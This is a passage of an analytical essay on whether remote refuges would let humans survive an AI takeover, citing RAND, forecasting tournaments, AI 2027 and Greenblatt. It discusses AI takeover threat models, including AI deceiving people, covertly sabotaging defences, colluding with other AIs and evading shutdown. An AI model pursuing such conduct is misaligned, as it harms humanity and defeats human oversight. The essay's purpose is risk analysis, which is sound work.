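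A little contact between groups would prevent most of this loss. A common rule of thumb in conservation is that one newcomer per generation, if they have offspring, is enough to keep separate populations from drifting far apart genetically. For people, that could mean one marriage between two islands every 25 years or so. Newcomers would also help a group recover from bad luck, as the Italian sailors did on Tristan. A group left with no men or no women could have children again if it joined another group.

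But somebody has to be able to make the journey. Polynesians lived on Pitcairn for centuries and traded with Mangareva, an island about 500 kilometres away. Archaeologists think the voyages stopped around 1500. When the *Bounty* mutineers landed, they found stone tools and carvings, but nobody was living there.

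## How much do many scattered refuges lower the odds of complete coverage?

Small groups scattered around the world may struggle to sustain a population, but scattering also makes it harder to kill them all. A strike fails to achieve complete coverage if it misses even one group, so each additional group is another chance for it to fail. Probability theory can be used to estimate this protection, but the estimate depends heavily on whether the groups' fates are independent.

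### A hundred chances to escape

Suppose there are n isolated groups and each has a probability p of escaping the strike. If what happens to one group has no bearing on the others, the chance that none escapes is

(1 − p)^n.

If 100 groups each have an independent 5% chance of escaping, the attacker's chance of killing all of them is 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%. On average five groups would escape, even though any particular group would probably die.

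The table gives the chance that no group escapes for some other values.

| Each group's chance of escape | 10 groups | 100 groups | 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | effectively zero |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | effectively zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The result depends mostly on n × p, the average number of groups that escape. If the average is one, the chance that none escape is about 37%, and if it is five, the chance is below 1%. Someone can therefore doubt the value of refuges while accepting that escape is possible. If each of 100 groups had a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping, the attacker would still reach them all about 90% of the time.

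Real groups would have different chances of escaping, so the calculation would multiply together each group's chance of not escaping. A single refuge with a 50% chance of escaping would add as much protection as 13 or 14 groups with a 5% chance each.

A group of 50 that escapes the strike might still die out within a few generations. If one in ten of the escaping groups lasted, and the groups never joined up, each of the 100 groups would have a 0.5% chance of both escaping and lasting. The chance that none did so would be 0.995^100, or about 61%. Eventual extinction could therefore be more likely than not, even though the refuges make immediate extinction very unlikely.

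### One weakness in common

Safety engineers have long known that backups are less independent than they look. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had 13 emergency diesel generators, enough to make a total loss of backup power extremely unlikely if they failed independently. In March 2011, one tsunami left only one of them working. That generator was air-cooled, while most of the others needed seawater, and it stood in a separate building that the flood did not disable.

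This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats many safeguards together. To include it in the calculation, let s be the probability that the strike exploits a weakness that all the refuges share. The chance that none escapes becomes

s + (1 − s)(1 − p)^n.

If s is 30% and each of 100 groups again has a 5% chance of escape, the chance of complete coverage is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.006 ≈ 0.304, or about 30%. That is about 50 times the earlier figure. Another 100 groups would make almost no difference, and even a million could not bring the chance below 30%. Halving s to 15% would lower it to about 15.5%.

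It helps much more to have refuges of different kinds. Suppose the 100 groups are of four kinds, with 25 of each, and each kind has its own 30% chance of a fatal weakness, unrelated to the others. The chance of losing all 25 groups of one kind is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95^25 ≈ 0.494,

and the chance of losing all four kinds is 0.494^4, or about 6%. If there were also a 5% chance of something that defeated every kind of refuge, the total would be about 11%.

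All these values are invented, because nobody has measured p or s. Uncertainty about p can greatly raise the estimated odds of complete coverage, because the attacker's ability affects every refuge, even if the refuges have nothing else in common. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker is so capable that no group could escape, and that otherwise each group has a 10% chance of escaping. Each group's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that all 100 die is now 50%, not 0.6%, because in half of the cases the number of groups makes no difference.

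The argument from numbers therefore depends mostly on whether the refuges would fail independently. Someone who lists hundreds of bunkers, islands and forest communities has shown that there are many refuges, but still has to show that no single cause would defeat them all.

### Which refuges would fail together?

The main things that refuges might share are air, supplies, climate and communications.

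| Refuge | Air | Supplies | Effect of a ruined climate | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunker | from outside, through filters | days of food in most civil shelters, rarely more than a year's anywhere | small until the stores run out | needs a warning to fill it |
| Submerged submarine | makes its own oxygen | usually three to four months' food at most | small until the crew lands | takes orders by radio |
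| Antarctic station in winter | open air, but almost no arrivals | about a year's food at the start, and imported fuel | mostly through the loss of imported food | in regular contact |
| Remote island | open air | some local food, imported fuel | threatens crops and fishing | in regular contact |
| Uncontacted people | open air | needs no deliveries | threatens the forest and rivers | none with the outside world |

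A submarine crew and an uncontacted forest community complement each other particularly well as refuges. The crew has its own air but soon runs out of food, while the community has food but breathes the same air as everyone else. A strike that reached one would not necessarily reach the other, so an attacker would have to solve two different problems at once.

Other refuges are numerous but not fully independent. Switzerland's many shelters would add very little to n in an attack without warning, because the lack of warning would leave nearly all of them empty. People who get their information through the same network might also all miss a warning or believe the same false message.

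Uncontacted peoples outnumber submarines at sea, but they are also more alike. If each of the 196 known groups had an independent 5% chance of surviving, the probability of losing them all would be about one in 23,000. But more than 95% of them live in the Amazon, where a severe drought or a regional epidemic could affect many together. If they were linked closely enough to amount to only ten independent groups, the probability of losing them all would be about 60%. Nobody knows the effective number of refuges, meaning the number of independent refuges that would give the same odds.

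Almost everyone outside a submarine breathes the same atmosphere, but not every danger in it reaches everyone. Most airborne hazards thin out with distance, and an infection generally needs people or animals to carry it. An Antarctic crew in July could therefore be safe from a disease that was killing everyone in Santiago.

Dependence on supplies takes longer to matter. On the day of the strike, a submarine, a polar station and a stocked bunker would fail for different reasons, if they failed at all. A year later, most would have run out of food, and their occupants would all have to cope with conditions on the surface. Refuges that were independent at first would then share a weakness, even if the attacker did nothing more.

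The value of s should be higher for a deliberate strike than for an asteroid or an ordinary pandemic, because a competent attacker would look for weaknesses that the refuges share, whereas a natural disaster exposes them only by accident. How much higher depends on whether such weaknesses exist.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND report by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, came close to a direct search for such a weakness. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed for an AI to kill everyone with any tools it might have.

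The team then tried to prove itself wrong. Its members were a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics, Vermeer explains in Scientific American. They doubted that the usual percentage estimates of AI risk were much use to policymakers, so they took three threats commonly regarded as existential and asked how an AI might exploit each one. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

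They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few weapons to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the usable farmland.

RAND's researchers took engineered pandemics more seriously. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, they could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. The main obstacle was that some communities would cut themselves off. An AI would have to reach them separately after the pandemic had killed most other people, and by then nobody would be left to maintain its machines.

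Ordinary climate change, even if accelerated, would not kill everyone, because people would move to whatever places remained habitable, including the poles. Far more extreme, deliberate heating might leave no such places. The report calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it could not identify anything an AI would contribute that people could not do themselves.

The three results fit the arithmetic of shared weaknesses quite well. Explosions happen in particular places, so people far away have a good chance of surviving. Infection spreads through contact, which most of humanity depends on but some communities can do without. Nobody on the surface can escape a change in the climate. RAND found the clearest threat of extinction in the climate case, where distance gives the least protection, even though nuclear weapons are much more violent.

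But none of the three threats would kill everyone at about the same moment. Extreme heating would take years, and people would notice. A pandemic would also take time to spread, and in RAND's account it would need a second stage to kill the survivors.

RAND acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so that one reached the people another had missed. How much this would help the attacker again depends on whether the methods fail independently. If one method spared one person in 10,000, about 820,000 people would survive it. If a second, unrelated method spared one in 100, about 8,200 would survive both. But correlation, which helps an attacker when refuges share a weakness, can also help survivors when they share a strength, such as remoteness, that protects them from both methods. Survivors of the first method would then be much more likely than average to survive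 the second, and if the second could not reach any of them, all 820,000 would still be alive.

They also warn that survivors could die out later, because a small population in a ruined society would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, even one no worse than those humanity has already survived.

### Four things an AI would need

Whatever the threat, the RAND team concluded that an AI could succeed only if it had all of the following:

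- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not discover its plan in time
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

None of the scenarios could happen by accident. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to. Developers are already trying to make AI systems more autonomous, and researchers have seen some systems scheme and deceive.

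Treating the requirements on a list like this as independent can make extinction look less likely than it is, just as treating refuges as independent makes them look safer than they are. Suppose each of the four requirements has a 40% chance of being met. Multiplying these chances gives 0.4^4, or about 2.6%. But the last three are all abilities, and an AI that was good enough at planning, engineering and persuasion might acquire them together. If it always acquired all three or none, the chance of meeting all four requirements would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

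The last requirement is the hardest to meet today, for the reasons AI Impacts gave about chips and power stations. An AI that could not meet it might kill nearly everyone and then stop working, while people on a few islands survived.

### What three known threats leave out

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. In its view, the study tries to predict what something far more intelligent than its authors would do. The Observatory, which works on such risks, also argues that an AI could take control without killing everyone and then cause extinction without needing to hurry.

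One reader replied that the Observatory should have offered a counterexample. The reader conceded that nobody can reason like a superhuman intelligence, but said that even a rogue AI would have limited tools and that RAND had deliberately kept to a narrow question.

Both have a point. One convincing scenario would refute the study's hypothesis, but rejecting three scenarios cannot establish it. RAND's negative result on nuclear war is useful for that case, but it provides little evidence about technologies that do not yet exist, and accounts of takeover that involve a total simultaneous strike usually assume such technologies. On the other hand, nobody can assess a weapon if all they know about it is that it works. If "something we haven't thought of" were a sufficient answer, it would defeat every argument that anything is safe.

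An unknown method would also have to work in Arctic winters, rainforests, deep water and sealed rooms on its first full-scale use, since nobody can rehearse an attack on the whole world. A very capable AI might predict the results well enough without a rehearsal, but that is a strong assumption, and we can't test it by counting refuges.

The dispute is mostly about the value of s in the formula, so arguments about islands and submarines are often arguments about how capable an AI could become. Someone who expects future AI to have roughly the abilities of a large, well-run state might put s for a sudden attack at 1% or less, which would make the number of refuges matter a lot. Someone who expects it to have technology centuries ahead of ours might put s at 90%, and 10,000 refuges would then be hardly better than 100.

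### What forecasters made of remote populations

RAND declined to give a probability, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked for hundreds of them in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts on various threats to humanity, only about 30 of whom specialised in AI. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win money for persuading others.

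The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 that Hadshar reports, and the last column gives the extinction forecast as a share of the catastrophe forecast.

| Forecasters and cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
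| AI experts on AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters on AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Superforecasters on nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Superforecasters on engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the median forecasts on the two questions may come from different people. It still suggests that both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave at least 5,000 people alive. The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely to end in extinction as a nuclear one. Although they thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe, they rated AI as the more likely cause of extinction.

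The experts' estimates were 5.6 times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. Most of the gap in their extinction estimates therefore came from disagreement about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at the 10% threshold, where remote populations hardly matter. The two groups differed much less about how likely such a catastrophe was to go on to kill nearly everyone.

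Remote populations help explain why both groups put extinction so far below catastrophe. In their written reasons, the teams stressed how hard it would be to reach everyone. One team thought 5,000 was an extremely small number, given that about two million people live in the Sahara and some 10,000 uncontacted people do not rely on the wider world at all. Another thought that tracking down enough people would take so many resources that an AI would have to make extinction its explicit goal. A third pointed out that humanity could survive even the worst biological attack if a single uncontacted community isolated itself completely.

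Several teams also doubted that an AI would try to kill people in remote places. They thought it unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for raw materials, and saw no reason for it to fear the people there. One team compared these people to raccoons, which pose no threat to an AI and which it would presumably not try to exterminate. This argument is about motive, so it doesn't show that a determined attacker would fail. It also makes the refuges' fates less independent, because an indifferent AI would leave nearly all remote communities alone, while one that wanted nobody left would go after them all.

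The forecasters who gave higher numbers tended to describe weaknesses that everyone shares. An AI might invent technologies nobody has yet imagined. It might also change the air or the temperature for its own purposes until people could no longer live on Earth, and it could do that without finding any remote communities.

The question covered any way an AI could kill nearly everyone by 2100, a span of 78 years. A total simultaneous strike is only one way that could happen, so the forecasters' estimate for such a strike should have been even lower.

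These numbers may depend on who was asked and how. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Both samples may have been unusual, in different ways. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. A member of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible to this effect because they were more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

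### How the forecasts have aged

The forecasters made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the forecasters had badly underestimated AI.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three benchmarks that test mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

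The same weakness had appeared in an earlier experiment, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' predictions fell furthest below the actual results. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

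The tournament results are not evidence that the experts were right about extinction too. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants who did well on the short-term questions held much the same range of views about long-term risk as those who did badly.

A follow-up survey helps show how much the mistake about AI progress matters. Participants in the survey assumed that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI that could do any human job, would exist by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median for extinction by 2200 was 3%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6% for 2100 and was 7% for 2200. The superforecasters' original forecasts were therefore low partly because they doubted that such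 AI would arrive in time, but they still thought extinction very unlikely when they assumed it would.

The survey result does not isolate the effect of remote populations, since people might also expect such an AI to be harmless or under control. The AI described in the survey could replace human workers, but a total simultaneous strike might require much more advanced technology.

The 2023 discussions between people worried about AI and sceptics were more relevant. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found that the arguments changed few minds. The two sides agreed about more than their forecasts suggest. According to the summary by Hadshar and the other researchers, both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping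 the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, which made a rapid extinction hard to believe. The worried group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans reached their continents. Neither comparison fits a simultaneous strike on everyone very well, because those animals disappeared over centuries or millennia, mostly without anybody intending it, and the sceptics' slowly changing world has never included an attacker trying to reach everyone.

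The sceptics said they would change their minds if they saw dangerous abilities in practice, such as an AI copying itself to other computers and avoiding shutdown. Such evidence could show that an AI was able to resist control, but it would show much less about whether the AI could reach a submarine, a polar station and a village in the Amazon on the same day.

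## Would refuges hold against an adversary that keeps acting?

Refuges suit disasters that subside, because their occupants only need to outlast them. An asteroid strikes once, and the dust it throws up settles within a few years. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect. A hostile AI, however, might still be running, with its factories intact, when the last bunker runs out of food.

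### Beckstead's verdict

Beckstead puts runaway AI among his "overkill" scenarios, in which people in refuges would die too. Some catastrophes, such as self-replicating machines that consume all life on Earth, are on that list because no refuge could physically withstand them. He includes runaway AI and alien invasion because hostile forces that powerful "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors".

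That is nearly his whole argument, made in two sentences that also cover aliens. He doesn't discuss how long the killing would take, what resources it would require or why an AI would bother to finish it. He was sorting more than a dozen catastrophes to find those in which a refuge might make a difference, so his brevity is understandable. But "runaway AI" covers a very wide range of capabilities. Aliens who had crossed interstellar space could presumably reach an island in the Southern Ocean, while an AI that had seized a few data centres and some thousands of robots might find that difficult.

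In their paper on islands, Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might find that killing small groups in remote places would take too many resources, if those groups posed no immediate risk to its interests. But they add that the AI's assessment of the risk might change over time. They also give this only two sentences, so neither position has much argument to support it.

The argument that reaching remote survivors would take too many resources is stronger for the first months than for later years. An AI that had just lost its human workforce would need its robots in power stations and chip factories, and a voyage to Tristan da Cunha would divert some of them. If its industry then grew a thousandfold, the same voyage would take a thousandth as large a share of its resources.

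People have made such voyages even when they had plenty of other uses for the ships. Turchin and Green mention that Germany used remote, unpopulated islands as secret bases during the Second World War, and that the Allies later sent cruisers to Kerguelen, the archipelago Turchin and Green like best as a refuge, to check whether any Germans were hiding there.

### How a yearly risk adds up

Suppose 100 groups survive a strike, and the adversary has a 10% chance each year of discovering and killing any particular group. The chance that a group lasts t years is

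0.9^t,

which is about 12% for 20 years and 0.5% for 50 years. If the groups' fates are independent, about 12 of them will remain after 20 years. After 50 years there is a 60% chance that none remains, a 31% chance that exactly one does and a 9% chance of more than one. Half the groups would be gone in less than seven years.

The 10% is invented, and the result changes enormously with it. The table shows how many of the 100 groups would remain on average.

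| Yearly chance of discovery | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98 | 95 | 90 |
| 1% | 82 | 61 | 37 |
| 5% | 36 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 12 | 0.5 | effectively none |

A second assumption is that every group is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 50 groups face a yearly risk of 19% and the other 50 a risk of 1%. The average in the first year is still 10%, but about 30 groups remain after 50 years, nearly all from the well-hidden half. The search gets harder over time because the remaining groups are mostly the ones that are hard to find.

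The risk could also change over time. If it started at 10% and fell by a fifth every year, because the adversary was wearing out or losing interest, about 60 of the 100 groups would never be found. Turchin and Green imagine a submarine outlasting such an adversary, a robot army that could not make its own spare parts. But if the risk started at only 1% and rose by a fifth every year, as it might with a fast-growing adversary, just 13 groups would remain after 20 years and none after 27.

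Independence matters as much here as it did for the strike itself. If finding one group always led to finding all the others, the average number of surviving groups after 20 years would still be 12, but that average would come from a 12% chance that all 100 were alive and an 88% chance that everyone was dead. After 50 years, the chance that anyone was alive would be 0.5%, compared with 40% if the groups' fates were independent.

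The example also assumes that discovery is always fatal and that nobody founds new groups. If half the groups the adversary found escaped, the yearly risk of destruction would be 5%. If groups grew by 3% a year, which is very fast for people, and split in two whenever they doubled, they could make up for losses of about 3% a year, but not 10%. Moving and splitting might also make people easier to notice, so survivors would have to choose between staying hidden and becoming numerous.

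### Survivors in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has two endings. In the one where companies and governments keep racing, an American and a Chinese AI secretly agree to serve their own interests at humanity's expense. A single successor, Consensus-1, replaces both and inherits their goals. By then everyone knows the AIs could overpower humanity, but months go by without any sign of treachery, and people's trust grows.

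By 2030, Consensus-1's factories and solar panels have filled the zones governments set aside for them and are spreading over the prairies and icecaps, and people are in the way. A sudden biological attack kills most people within hours. The few survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines, are then "mopped up by drones".

That clause is all the scenario offers on how refuges fail. It fits RAND's point that an attacker would need to follow up a first strike, but it does not explain why the follow-up works. The explanation is the industrial growth described earlier in the story. By the end of 2028, about eighteen months before the attack, the factories are making a million robots a month, and the robot economy is doubling in less than a year. Readers who accept that growth will probably accept that the drones would work, but the scenario has no separate argument about bunkers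 or submarines for those who doubt it.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledged how speculative this part was. They compared it to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player, and wrote that they were not particularly attached to this version of events. They gave a concrete account because writing only that "the AI would find a way" would have taught them and their readers very little.

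### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the attacker's technology in the AI 2027 scenario advances rapidly while everyone else's stays much the same. He points out that people in the scenario have cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

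He gives a rough calculation for airborne disease. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate detection of infections by three, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by one and a half:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

An outbreak dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, causes about 12 to 18 new cases per case where nobody is immune, so these measures could be just about enough to stop it. Buterin also expects constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses to make a silent worldwide infection much harder.

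Homes and offices with clean air would be partial refuges for billions of people, and unlike most bunkers, they would already have people in them when a surprise attack came.

Buterin writes that a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and that his measures would not cover mirror organisms or mosquito-sized drones, though he doubts that these could win as suddenly. He hopes mainly for deterrence, because an AI that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose, and a high chance of even partial failure might persuade it not to attack.

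His defences depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run the world's physical security, and they are not all puppets of the leading AI.
- The leading AI cannot hack everyone else's defences and disable them immediately.
- It does not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Buterin thinks the first could go either way, depending on choices people make over the next few years. He is more hopeful than most security experts about the second, because software developers with very capable AI could find a program's bugs before releasing it. For the third, he wants people to have their own AI assistants that are loyal to them and can spot manipulation.

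### What the scenario's authors concede

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers Buterin's essay point by point. He accepts that real events would probably be much less clean than the story, and can easily imagine "a messy war" instead of one decisive blow. He and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the text short and simple.

He also agrees that defences like Buterin's might prevent a sudden, total victory, but doesn't think they would stop the AI from winning the war. Even if France made its power grid and computer networks unhackable, it would still have to defeat a robot army built by the combined industries of the United States and China.

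Kokotajlo mainly disagrees about who would own the second-strongest AI. He expects the leading companies to have bought, joined or crushed their rivals by 2028, so nearly all the advanced technology in the story would belong to AIs working towards the same misaligned goals. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, added in the same discussion that these AIs could fail to develop a defence that threatened to block a takeover, or supply a poor version of it.

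The researcher Tom Davidson was more optimistic. He thought an AI that kept failing at useful defensive work might give itself away, especially if human experts had already thought of the ideas it was missing. Kokotajlo thought an AI could avoid suspicion by making a show of funding other defensive projects. He also feared that friendly AIs six months behind the leader would lose, but Davidson thought six months mattered little when robots and factories take years to build.

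Having several AIs would not necessarily help. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that if all of them were misaligned, they might join forces against humanity and divide what they won. Davidson asked why none of them would inform on the others in exchange for resources, since people could use their legal institutions to make such an offer credible. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or could tell which AI was being honest.

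Buterin's case is therefore strongest if many countries and companies have similar technology, and weakest in the world that *AI 2027* describes, where one side has nearly all of it. The same is true of refuges, since filters, sealed doors and hiding places help much less when the attacker also controls what the defenders can build.

The authors have since changed their dates more than once. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports an update that moved the date for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every mental task, to 2034. The update gave no date for humanity's destruction. In a 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. He thought AIs would more likely than not turn on people under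 current conditions.

His group, the AI Futures Project, wrote its new scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told his interviewer that even such a plan would leave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### Death as a side effect

An AI could also kill the remaining people without looking for them. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, an educational site run by specialists and volunteers, grants that people in remote, harsh places might survive a nuclear or biological attack, and that an AI might not bother to target them. But they would still be living on a planet that the AI was using for something else, and that use could kill them.

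The argument starts with the claim that a superintelligence in full control of the world could expand its industry exponentially, doubling it much faster than people are used to, until it reached the limits of the solar system's matter and energy. It might cover the land with power stations and data centres, heat the surface with waste energy, capture sunlight before it reached the Earth, or take the planet apart for raw materials. It could do any of this out of indifference to people, without being hostile to them.

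Some rough physics shows how soon waste heat could matter. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Nine doublings of energy use would bring it to

20 × 2^9 ≈ 10,000 terawatts,

or more than 8% of the absorbed sunlight. If all of that were extra heat, the surface would warm by about 6°C, without counting any effect on clouds, ice or water vapour. Between the twelfth and thirteenth doublings, industry would heat the planet as much as the sun does, and the average surface temperature would approach 70°C. At one doubling every 20 years, roughly the pace of today's economy, that would take about 250 years. At one doubling a year, it would take less than 13.

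Output can grow faster than energy use, and an AI might move its heaviest industry into space. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat than reactors, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the surface anyway, but they would take the land and light that plants need.

Yudkowsky and Soares end the story in their book with a superintelligence that boils the oceans to cool its machines. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they accept that the specific technologies in it are speculative. They are more confident that such a system would push its technology close to the physical limits, and they think the consequences would reach beyond the Earth however close to those limits it got.

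This would be a common-cause failure that reached every refuge. Remote islanders and uncontacted peoples would lose their crops, fish and forests. Submarines would lose the sea, and underground refuges would lose the cooler rock or water that carries away their heat. Even the surface-independent refuge that Baum and colleagues describe could not survive the dismantling of the planet around it. Everyone would die even if the yearly chance of discovery were zero.

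Beckstead notes that several of his overkill scenarios could also count as very long-term environmental damage, which refuges would do little to protect against. For runaway AI, this argument supports his verdict better than the two sentences about hostile forces do, because it doesn't depend on the AI finding anyone.

The answer depends on the AI's aims and on whether it succeeds. AISafety.info lists the exceptions. People might never build a superintelligence, or they might align it, control it or stop it partway through a takeover. The AI might also care a little about humans, perhaps because of a deal. Much of the debate over whether anyone would survive a completed takeover is about how likely that last exception is.

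### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people then alive would die, on average across the possible outcomes, and that there is about a 25% chance of human extinction, which he defines as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years.

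| Cause | Deaths short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, extinction included | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people, or to change them in ways as bad as death | 8% chance of many deaths, extinction included | 4% |
| The takeover itself | about 25% of people die on average, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% |

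The extinction column adds up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share of people killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The third row is the closest to a total simultaneous strike, although it also covers failed takeover attempts and killings that help an AI hold on to power. It accounts for only about a fifth of the extinction risk. Most of the rest comes from industrial expansion, against which islands and submarines would be almost useless. If Greenblatt is roughly right, even perfect protection against a surprise attack would leave most of that risk.

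He also expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because their victory would otherwise be less certain. An overwhelmingly strong AI might take control without killing many people. The AIs with the most reason to attempt a total strike may therefore be less able to complete it.

Greenblatt describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. They are useful mainly because he shows how he reached his figures, so a reader who disagrees can see which figure to change.

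### Would it be cheap to spare people?

Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction as low as 25% because he thinks a powerful AI would give up almost nothing by keeping people alive. Doing so would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If the AI planned to use resources far beyond the solar system, the delay would reduce the amount it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Even a very weak wish to keep humans alive might be enough for it to accept that loss.

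He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have such a wish. It might pick up some concern for people from its training. It might also expect other powerful beings, such as aliens it met later, to reward it for having kept humans alive. He gives a 20% chance that a weak wish would fail to protect people, so the chance that it exists and works is

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or about 70%. He then allows for AIs that care about people a great deal and AIs that do not want rapid growth, which brings the chance that industry kills a high fraction of people down from about 30% to 25%.

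A weak wish could fail in several ways. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. Several AIs might compete so fiercely that none could risk slowing down. Or an AI might never get round to a task that mattered so little to it, as people and organisations often fail to do small, easy things they would quite like to do.

Greenblatt points out that an AI that spared humans might still boil the oceans and destroy all other life while keeping people in a shelter. The shelter would be a refuge, possibly a very reliable one, but its occupants would live there only as long as the AI wanted them to.

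Yudkowsky and Soares calculate in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* that keeping eight billion people alive at about 100 watts each would take 800 gigawatts, which is very little for something that can harvest the energy of stars. They still think a superintelligence would not provide that energy unless it cared more about keeping people alive than about its other uses for the energy.

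Yudkowsky makes the same point with money in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would give up about 0.000000045% of the energy by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and he does not give that much to everyone who asks.

The comparison shows that being able to spare something easily is not a reason to give it. But it doesn't settle whether an AI would have a reason to keep people alive, since rich people do give far more than $77 to causes they care about even slightly. Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no such reason would let everyone die, so he and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about how likely an AI is to have one.

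Soares thinks an AI is very unlikely to care about people even a little. He argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that getting it to do so, in a way that lasted as it became more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. With that figure in place of 85%, industrial expansion would kill nearly everyone in most takeovers.

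*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes a more hopeful view of training. Learning from an enormous amount of human writing, together with partly successful efforts to give them good values, might leave today's language models with some regard for humanity's future. This regard might resemble the reluctance people would probably feel about letting a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out. Humanity would then survive, but with only the resources the AIs gave it.

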